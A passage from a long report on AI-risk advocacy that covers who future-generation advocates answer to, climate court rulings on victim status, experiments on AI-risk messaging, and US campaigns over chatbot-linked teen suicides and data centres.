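Members found it harder to decide whom they answered to. As one interviewee said of future generations, "they don't get to chime in because: no time travel". Some members refused to say that they represented future people at all, because it seemed impossible to have a lawyer's duty to a client who could not communicate with them. One proposed the term "internal accountability", meaning that advocates would answer to their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing as much good as they could. Members tried not to guess too much about what future people would value. They reasoned that most people in any century would want to survive and would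 prefer not to inherit decisions they could not reverse.

Internal accountability is weak, because people who answer only to their own reasoning can easily excuse themselves. Some of the advocates worried about this and reminded one another that $5,000 spent on an event about the long-term future could have saved a child from a preventable illness. These reminders may well have made them more careful with money, but gave nobody outside the group any power to correct them.

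The advocates disagreed about how much weight to give the views of people alive now. One thought that following those views might be "almost irresponsible", because people tend to neglect unlikely disasters and distant generations. Most wanted to be accountable to present people as well as future ones, and were troubled by how few kinds of people took part. Bliss cites a 2020 survey of effective altruists in which about 71% were male, 76% were white and the median age was 27. Some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because these seemed to draw attention away from their own citizens' problems.

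A Kenyan member of the project ran an 11-week course for around 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found concern for the far future "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty and corruption. He reported that by the end they rated people in the far future as the most deserving cause. This is encouraging for the advocates, though the students may have told their teacher what they thought he wanted to hear.

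Bliss was struck by how readily the advocates doubted themselves. They distrusted anyone who sounded too certain, and some organisations in the field offered prizes for the best criticism of their priorities. Many avoided calling themselves longtermists or effective altruists because they thought a group identity would make it harder to change their minds. They were also wary of strong emotion. One had worked on animal welfare, where colleagues often "cry together" in meetings. Another remembered that left-wing protests had offered certainty, belonging and "a clear enemy".

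These norms seem to Bliss "point-by-point the exact opposite" of the frames that sociologists consider essential for building a broad movement. Somebody who keeps mentioning that AI may turn out to be safe will struggle to draw many people to a protest. The advocates knew that their way of talking didn't suit every audience, and they often played down their uncertainty with officials. "You need to speak a different dialect with them," one said.

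Bliss did not test whether the advocates' caution reduced their support. Many of them were not trying to build a mass movement and feared that one would politicise the issue. If officials settle most policy on issues that get little public attention, quiet expert advice might achieve more than a march. But it leaves the advocates open to the question of who asked them to speak. Bliss recommends a larger and more diverse movement, and hopes it can grow without losing its focus on neglected dangers. Growth would mean that more people alive now had accepted the advocates' claim, though future people would still not have given them permission.

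### How courts deal with missing victims

Courts usually hear complaints only from people affected by the alleged wrong. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court partly overcame this obstacle in a climate case. The country's climate law set emissions targets up to 2030 but contained too little detail about what would follow. The court reasoned that if Germans used up most of their emissions allowance by then, the government might later have to restrict almost every kind of freedom. Many of the complainants were young enough to live under those restrictions, so the law already threatened their rights.

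Bliss considers this case perhaps the most striking example of a court protecting future generations. The judges referred to a "special duty of care" for the benefit of future generations, but said that people not yet born do not hold rights in the present. The case succeeded because living people would be harmed later in their lives. Parliament soon tightened the 2030 emissions target from 55% to 65% below 1990 levels.

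The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in April 2024. KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of older women, and four of its members argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* explains that the Court does not generally allow people to sue simply in the public interest. The Court therefore had to decide who counted as a victim of climate change, which affects everyone.

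The Court said that an individual qualifies as a victim only if they are intensely exposed to climate risks and urgently need protection because there is no workable way to reduce the harm. None of the four women met this test. Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, explains in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) that Switzerland had reduced deaths from heat through information campaigns and other measures, and that the women could take further precautions themselves. Successful prevention had therefore made it harder for them to qualify as victims.

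The Court nevertheless heard the association's complaint and ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. To decide whether the association could bring the case, the judges considered whether it was lawfully set up, existed to defend people's rights against climate change, and genuinely represented those affected. In Saward's terms, the judges were an audience testing a representative claim. The people the association represented were alive, however. The judges recognised that later generations would probably suffer more, but said that states' duties under the European Convention on Human Rights extend to people living now.

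*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim status* calls it paradoxical that an association can complain on behalf of people who could not complain themselves, and argues that the result effectively shuts out individual victims. Pavli replies that many legal systems allow groups to sue over harms spread thinly across a large population, as when a company slightly overcharges millions of customers. He is defending his own court, but the comparison is reasonable.

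Later rulings have mostly followed the same pattern. The Court has refused to treat individuals as victims in climate cases against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway. Kınık (2025) reports in *The ECtHR’s Take on Victim Status and its Recent Climate Change Cases* that in the Norwegian case, in October 2025, the Court heard the environmental group Greenpeace Nordic but not the individuals who had joined it. Greenpeace then lost its case. In the Austrian case, the Court held that nobody has a right to a particular climate measure, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels.

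The opposite happened in January 2025, in a case about decades of illegal waste dumping around Naples. According to ClientEarth's *Victim or not?*, the Court heard individuals and dismissed the associations' complaints, although around 2.9 million people lived in the affected area. Evidently, the number of people at risk did not disqualify the Swiss women. Residents near Naples could point to polluted land where they lived, whereas the heat in Zurich is not tied to a particular site.

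An uncontrolled AI system might threaten everyone in much the same way, so a court that followed this approach would probably prefer to hear an association. The association would still have a harder case than KlimaSeniorinnen, because judges in climate cases could rely on measured warming, broad scientific agreement and targets governments had already accepted. Even with such evidence, judges may think politicians should decide. *Litigating for the Future* (Koistinen, 2025) cites a Washington State case that judges dismissed because they thought it belonged to the other branches of government. Winning may not be enough either. Two months after the KlimaSeniorinnen ruling, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

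### Offices for future generations

Some governments have appointed an official to speak for later generations. Wales did so under a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. In *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026), Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner, told the new Welsh Government to think about the next 100 years as well as its first 100 days. Unlike Bono, he has a legal mandate, but it comes from living politicians.

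*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, records repeated complaints about the law's "lack of teeth". The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body, which must then respond to any recommendations but need not follow them. Commissioners had used this power only twice, and relied on ministers for funding. Several organisations said nobody had yet used the law successfully to challenge a public body's decision. The committee recommended considering whether to let the commissioner start legal challenges.

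The Welsh Government has a more favourable view. In a written answer to a Senedd member (*WQ98173*, 2026), the minister said that reviews had helped embed the law in the processes they examined. A former commissioner, Sophie Howe, told the committee that merely threatening a review had sometimes led to action. This influence is hard to measure, because a minister who changes course may have had other reasons.

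Two academics warned the committee against giving commissioners for future generations too much power. Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and the post lasted only one term. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008, but a new constitution reduced the role to deputy ombudsman a few years later. Politicians may tolerate such commissioners only while they can ignore them, but two countries are very thin evidence for a general rule.

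Governments are more willing to endorse future generations in principle than in practice. According to Bliss's review of the research, 81 national constitutions mention them. In September 2024, UN members promised to take their needs into account in a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. The members took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations but did not create the post.

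### Speaking as someone from 2060

Tatsuyoshi Saijo and other Japanese researchers have tried a different method, called Future Design. They ask some participants in a discussion to imagine that they belong to a later generation and to argue on its behalf.

In a laboratory experiment that Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo published in 2017, groups of three chose between two ways of sharing money. One gave them more but left less for later groups. When no one spoke for later groups, 28% chose the other, sustainable option. When one member had that role, 60% did.

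The researchers also took the method to Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, in 2015. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, and others as if they were living there in 2060. The first groups tended to begin with present needs and complaints. The groups imagining 2060 paid more attention to the town's long-term strengths and were more willing to take on difficult projects. The two sides then had to negotiate a common plan, which included many of the ideas from the groups imagining 2060.

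These results suggest that giving someone the job of speaking for future people can change a decision even when there are no past victims. However, participants may have acted generously because they could tell what the researchers wanted, and volunteers are under less pressure than a government facing an election. The method also doesn't show what people in 2060 will think, and a resident who loves railways can imagine that they will love railways too.

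The exercise would have to change for extinction, because participants cannot speak as residents of a town where nobody is left. Campaigners could instead ask officials to imagine that humanity had survived and to explain what earlier people had done to make that possible.

### The people whom delay would kill

People who want faster AI also speak for victims nobody can identify yet. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and compares preventing life-saving AI to murder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. If he is right, the survival of some people with cancer or dementia will depend on whether the technology arrives in time.

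Medicine offers a precedent. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress made companies prove that new drugs worked. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists disputed his estimates, but he described a real problem. Newspapers could show a child harmed by thalidomide, but nobody could identify a patient who died because a company never developed a drug.

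Around 60 million people die each year, and for simplicity we can treat all these deaths as due to disease or old age. If advanced AI would eventually prevent all such deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 60 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

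The argument that delay costs lives is especially strong against campaigners who leave future people out of their case. Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to want technology to advance quickly, because they may die before it can help them. But if his figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives counts too, a delay that costs 60 million lives would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of extinction by slightly less than one in 100 million.

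A year's delay could reduce the risk substantially if it is spent finding and fixing dangerous faults, but could increase it if a less careful rival catches up. Researchers could also find out how much medical progress depends on the most powerful general systems. Specialised programs already predict the shapes of proteins, and a pause on general systems need not stop them. If hospitals and regulators still need years to test each new drug, faster discovery will save fewer people than Amodei hopes. Supporters of faster AI can reply that general systems would speed up the trials too. Researchers could check this by seeing whether AI has already shortened any trials.

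Many of the people whom delay would harm are alive and already ill, so unlike the unborn, they can speak for themselves. In 1988, people with AIDS and their supporters surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Researchers can test Andreessen's claim to speak for patients by asking people with incurable diseases how much risk to everyone else, including their own children, they would accept for an earlier cure.

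## Tests of AI risk messages on the public and on legislators

A message about AI can change belief, concern, salience or action, and raising one may not raise the others. Somebody may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but rarely worry about it, or rank AI as the most important problem but never sign a petition. Action matters most to campaigners but is the hardest to measure, so researchers often ask people what they would do rather than observe what they do.

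### Choosing the best and worst message

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online about which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the best and the worst.

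Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as the worst. Existential risk had the lowest average, though it did slightly better among 18-to-24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas many would call every message important on an ordinary rating scale. But it shows only how the messages compare. Suppose one message would persuade 12% of people to write to a politician and another would persuade 10%. If nearly everyone can tell that the first is slightly stronger, the second will finish far behind in the ranking, although a campaign that used it would get almost as many letters. The ranking would look the same if the figures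 were 0.12% and 0.10%. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that saw no message, so their test can't show whether any of the 18 messages would have made people more likely to act.

A campaign also doesn't need to persuade the average person. A message that bored 98% of American adults and brought the other 2% onto the streets would do badly in this test, but it would produce a protest of about five million people.

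With only three messages per theme, a single unpopular message can also greatly lower a theme's score. In the mental health theme, people rated a message about an AI therapist that left somebody doubting what was real very poorly. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as the best about as often as the worst.

Even the theme that tested best may not lead to much action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

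Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want governments to reduce catastrophic AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that extinction would come last. But they recommend that campaigners begin with everyday harms, which the result supports.

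The ranking only partly fits the idea that campaigns need past victims. The children theme had identified victims, and focus group participants kept mentioning Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Yet messages about jobs did better than those about children, although much of the job loss people fear has not happened. Messages about weapons of mass destruction beat those about inequality and mental health, even though nobody has used AI to carry out a massacre with such a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world security helped. If so, a danger without past victims can still compete with other concerns when people already fear something like it.

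### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people turn away from warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect the warning to.

The first reason comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves by pushing the thought away or clinging more firmly to their existing beliefs and culture. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI titled their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to this theory, the title would catch people's attention and then make most of them dismiss the argument.

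Psychologists have published several hundred experiments in support of the theory, and an influential review put the average effect at 0.82 of a standard deviation, which is very large. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) describes two attempts to reproduce the standard result. In the first, 101 Norwegian students wrote about either death or toothache and then judged patriotic and unpatriotic essays. The second tested the effect on patriotism among 784 Americans online. Thinking about death did not make people more patriotic in either experiment, and it did not affect other outcomes, such as support for democratic values or how generously people would share a lottery prize. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a project by 21 laboratories with about 2,200 participants, also failed to reproduce a well-known experiment of this kind,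 although defenders of the theory disputed the analysis.

These failures damage the theory, but they don't settle whether people avoid messages about death. The experiments tested whether a reminder of death makes people defend their country or culture, and none recorded whether people stopped reading a warning about extinction. People may well avoid unpleasant subjects even if the theory's more surprising predictions are wrong. But *The Day After* drew an enormous audience, and fear appeals usually persuade people a little, so it's unlikely that they always fail when the subject is death.

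The second explanation has better support, because many experiments have found that people underestimate exponential growth. If a system's abilities double every four months, they will be 512 times as great after three years. Someone who expects the same absolute gain every four months will predict only a tenfold increase. But people can accept that AI might be dangerous without following the mathematics, and most Americans are already at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Poor intuition about growth may explain why people doubt that the danger is close, but not why those who are already worried do so little about it.

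Personal experience may explain why messages about jobs and children scored high, but it explains the rest of the ranking less well. Few Americans have lived through an attack with a weapon of mass destruction and a great many have had mental health problems, yet messages about weapons scored higher than messages about mental health. People without children also ranked the messages about children second, so people evidently did not need to be parents to respond to them.

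Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three explanations applies to AI. A simpler explanation may be that people prefer to act on problems they expect to happen. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which the public considered catastrophe from AI unlikely.

### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that came closer to measuring action. The lab says in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that it tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. The arguments covered harms including job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms, environmental damage and extinction. The argument about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most, while job losses ranked much lower and extinction came last.

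That account gives the order but no scores. The scores in circulation come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder who is new to the subject. According to the post, the trial took place in Britain and the researchers registered their plans in advance. On an index of willingness to act, it reports scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

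If the lab set the best argument at 100 and scored the others against it, the index, like the American ranking, would not show how large the differences were. The top and bottom arguments could differ by only a few percentage points in people's stated willingness, so a score of 14 does not mean that the argument about extinction was a seventh as effective as the best one.

Over a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing an online petition takes only a moment. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than those who read about data centres. The trial may also have been too small to detect modest differences. If each person read one argument, each argument had around 300 readers. With about a quarter of them signing, the signing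 rates for two arguments would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The lab also reports that willingness to act was linked more strongly to anger than to fear or anxiety. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* goes further and calls anger the only emotion that predicted action. Either way, the link is a correlation, and people who are already politically active may get angry more easily. The lab had also expected anger to matter before it ran the trial, listing it in a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence as the most obvious of five ingredients of a successful movement.

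The lab's funding is another reason for some caution. The lab named the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in a request for money on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. ZNetwork reports that the fund has since given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. The lab's advance registration would have made it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards, but a researcher can still unintentionally write a livelier paragraph about water shortages than about extinction. The lab also warned in its Manifund request that messages which work in an experiment may fail to mobilise people outside it.

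Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, which makes the finding more credible than either test could alone. Jobs came first in America but well behind the leading theme in Britain. The difference may be partly because the American test had no environmental theme. It therefore couldn't show whether data centres would have beaten jobs there.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest in early 2026, says that Social Change Lab's research also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but not the issue that made people most willing to act. A campaigner who chose a message by asking people what frightened them could therefore miss the one most likely to make them act.

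### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction campaigns fear that warnings about a distant catastrophe will make people care less about harms that AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly varied whether people saw news headlines about catastrophe, immediate problems or benefits.

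Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present AI harms, which worried them more throughout. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which is otherwise critical of campaigns about extinction, treats this as good news.

These experiments are the strongest evidence that a short warning about a catastrophe without past victims can affect the public, because random assignment shows that the headlines caused the change in concern. But the experiments measured concern just after people read the headlines, and did not test whether anyone remembered the warning a month later or acted on it.

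The two causes could still compete despite this result. People can tell a researcher that they are very worried about both biased algorithms and extinction, because worrying about one does not stop them worrying about the other. But parliamentary time and newspaper front pages are limited, so a minister who spends a year on one AI bill may have to drop another. Whether that happens depends on politicians and editors, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

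### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard University about AI risk, based on his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised common objections, before the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on matching surveys that 89 of about 180 attendees completed before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Most respondents, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times.

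Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts may have found Kestin's objections more convincing, but two people are far too few to show that.

This audience was very different from the general public. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and at the start half of them put the chance of disaster at around 50% or more. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The study had no comparison audience that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-authored the study of his event.

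Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to rise. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anybody later joined a campaign or wrote to Congress, so the study is weak evidence about action. It does suggest that an hour's discussion with a willing listener need not score as low as a one-line message.

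Even brief messages may raise people's concern. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot experiment in which 79% of respondents said they became more concerned about catastrophic risks after spending about three minutes with educational material. That figure relies on respondents' own reports, which may be biased because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its author hopes for.

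The main studies measured quite different things.

| Study | People | What it measured | Result for extinction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which messages people say would make them act | Last of six themes | Ranks messages without measuring how well any of them works |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act, and signing a petition | Last of 11 arguments | Petition total does not separate the arguments |
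| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Concern | Concern about catastrophe rose | Measured straight after a brief message |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Belief and stated priority | Both rose | Self-selected audience, no comparison group |

These results are compatible, because a message about extinction can make people think the danger is greater but be less effective than other messages at getting them to act. That is roughly what the pessimistic case against such campaigns predicts, although none of these studies compared a warning about the future with news of a particular death.

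### Did concern about losing control halve?

Experiments show how a message can affect the people who see it. Polls might show whether years of warnings have changed the views of the wider public, but two accounts of the polls contradict each other. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries.

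The steady figure is more credible. Seismic carried out that survey in June 2025, and a survey taken in one month can't measure a change over two years by itself, so the 67% must come from an earlier poll. Unless both polls asked similar people the same question, the fall may only reflect a change of wording, since far fewer people will say they are "very concerned" than concerned at all. Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that concern has not fallen.

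Another reason to be careful with the forum post is that its author credits Trippenbach and colleagues with an argument that does not appear in their paper. The argument is that a story about extinction fails because it offers no victim to rescue, whereas the paper's third explanation is about the lack of personal experience.

Describing public concern as "steady" is also rough, because the description rests on several polls that asked different questions. GovAI's research overview *What does the public think about AI* warns that such findings need careful interpretation. The best check is to compare responses to the same question from the same pollster over time. In YouGov's polls, worry that AI will end humanity rose sharply among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 and barely changed among conservatives, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in concern.

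AI is still not a leading issue for the public. Britons polled by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, were much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low for years, even when famous scientists signed public warnings, whereas searches about AI and suicide rose steeply after news of Raine's death. Campaigners seem to have persuaded many people that the danger is real, but not that it is urgent.

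### Briefing legislators

A message that does badly with the public may still work on politicians, who can spend an hour on an explanation and have some power to act on it. ControlAI, a campaigning organisation based in London, has tried this on a larger scale than most. Its staff meet British parliamentarians, tell them directly that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to support a public statement that mentions this risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

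Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties, roughly a third of them from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords and a third from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she reports that most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a team of three eventually persuaded over 100 parliamentarians to give their public support.

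This is an impressive result for three people, and it counts against the view that politicians will listen only to victims. The parliamentarians had warnings from well-known scientists and company heads, but no bereaved families to hear from and no past catastrophe to investigate. They were also asked to do very little, since signing a statement does not take money from a hospital or commit anybody to vote against their party.

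It is harder to say how much the message itself contributed. ControlAI reports its own results, and the politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation. A friendly, well-prepared visitor might have won just as many signatures with a briefing about deepfakes. The five legislatures have about 1,700 members, so the 100 supporters make up around 6%. The supporters have not yet obtained what they asked for, because the British government's promised AI bill has stalled.

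Researchers have run at least one experiment on how to interest legislators in AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators. They randomly varied whether the email told a story or offered expert information, and tracked whether legislators followed the links. Legislators did so about as often in either case. The emails concerned the ethics and economics of AI rather than extinction, and following a link does not show that a legislator would vote for a law. But the result gives campaigners no reason to think that legislators, unlike the public, respond only to technical evidence.

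ControlAI could test its own message in a similar way. It could randomly choose which parliamentarians hear about extinction first and which hear about fraud or harm to children, then make the same request of both groups. With 100 people in each group and about half of them agreeing to sign, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. That would still be enough to find out whether a message that came last with the public also does much worse than the alternatives with politicians.

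## Chatbot deaths, data centres and catastrophic risk: three AI campaigns compared

Experiments on messages measure opinions, signatures and clicks. Three recent American campaigns allow a rough comparison using evidence about laws. Parents whose children died after using chatbots have asked for limits on those products. Residents have fought data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Other campaigners have asked for rules on the most advanced models in case they cause a catastrophe. The parents could name their children, and the residents could point to a building site and an electricity bill. The campaigners on catastrophe relied mostly on forecasts until AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026.

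### What the parents won

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. By September 2026, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 American lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children.

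OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Character.AI contested Garcia's claims, and Google said it had no part in designing the chatbot. Both companies settled with her and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided how far the chatbot was to blame. The journalist Cecilia Kang reports that the settlement terms are secret.

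Searches about AI and suicide rose steeply after Adam's death. The rise is better evidence of attention than of demand for a law, since people may have searched because they were curious, or because they were worried about their own children.

Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Six weeks later, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar anyone under 18 from using companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or therapist. On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0, with several bereaved parents in the room.

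Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* credits the families' testimony for the vote. So does Hawley, who had good reason to stress their role. But the senators had also made the bill easier to support. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), they limited the age checks to companion chatbots and softened the criminal ban on sexual conversations with minors, though they also raised the fine to $250,000 per offence.

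The committee vote did not quickly lead to a law. In September, NPR reported that there were still no federal laws governing AI systems or their developers. In late October, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths had already had a similar experience. Kang describes a 2024 Senate hearing where more than a dozen of them held up photographs and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stood up to apologise. The Senate then passed the Kids Online Safety Act by a huge majority, but it failed in the House. Two years later, the House approved its own package of child safety measures, as PYMNTS reported in *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several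 senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved a new version of the Kids Online Safety Act, but Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, notes that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. The parents could point to identified victims, which had helped them win a hearing, an apology and several lopsided votes, but not a federal law.

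States moved faster, and early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 of them (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). California's legislature had already passed two in 2025. SB 243 required companies to tell users that they were talking to a machine and to add some safeguards for minors. AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Several industry groups first opposed both bills, then backed SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064 after winning concessions (Lima-Strong, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 a few hours later (CBS News, *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*).

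In September 2026, Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the ceremony, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) describes speakers in tears. Companies must find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child, and must assess the risks to children before releasing a companion chatbot. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use one for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) adds that the law requires independent audits, allows some private lawsuits and sets penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations. OpenAI, which the Raines are still suing, publicly supported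 the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

New York followed in October with a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for children, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot is a real person. The state attorney general can sue companies that break the ban.

### Who wrote the chatbot laws?

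Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana died by suicide in Colorado in 2023, aged 13, after using Character.AI's chatbots. Montoya went to state legislators to help design a law, and one of them promised to ask for her views. According to NPR, he introduced a bill in February 2026 without consulting her. A person with knowledge of the matter told NPR a health charity had worked on the bill with Google. A Republican legislator said a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor a chatbot bill.

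Both sources were anonymous, so the evidence about Google's role in Colorado is weaker than the evidence about the law's contents. The law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines, an exemption that could cover Google's Gemini. The law's sponsor told NPR that commercial uses of AI needed enough exemptions and that he wanted to stop chatbots from forming intimate relationships with children.

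Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found very similar bills in Colorado and five other states. The bills limited who could sue, and all but one exempted chatbots within another service. Google had openly supported three of the six. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said it had not seen any model bill. Similar wording may also spread because legislators copy one another, and all six bills resembled a law that Oregon had just passed.

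Montoya's experience shows that a bereaved parent can help put a problem on the agenda and still have little control over the remedy. In Kingdon's terms, Juliana's death was part of the problem stream, while companies had lawyers ready to supply proposals for the policy stream.

### Data centres

Opponents of data centres complain about electricity prices, water use, noise and air pollution. These harms are local and seldom fatal, though dirty air can shorten lives without leaving an identified victim. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time" he asked people about their problems. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site run by Elon Musk's xAI.

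On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. They voted for limits in 40 of the 41 contests counted by Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 restrictive measures. The total depends on which measures are included, but the result was lopsided on either count.

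Voters often approved milder measures than the headlines implied. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests widespread bans, whereas Bonatesta lists five full bans and 12 partial ones. Many measures apply only to sites that draw more than a set amount of power, typically 25 megawatts, or last for a limited time, such as 180 days. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that state law also often protects projects that already have permission. It suggests that existing data centres could charge higher rents because the limits will reduce competition.

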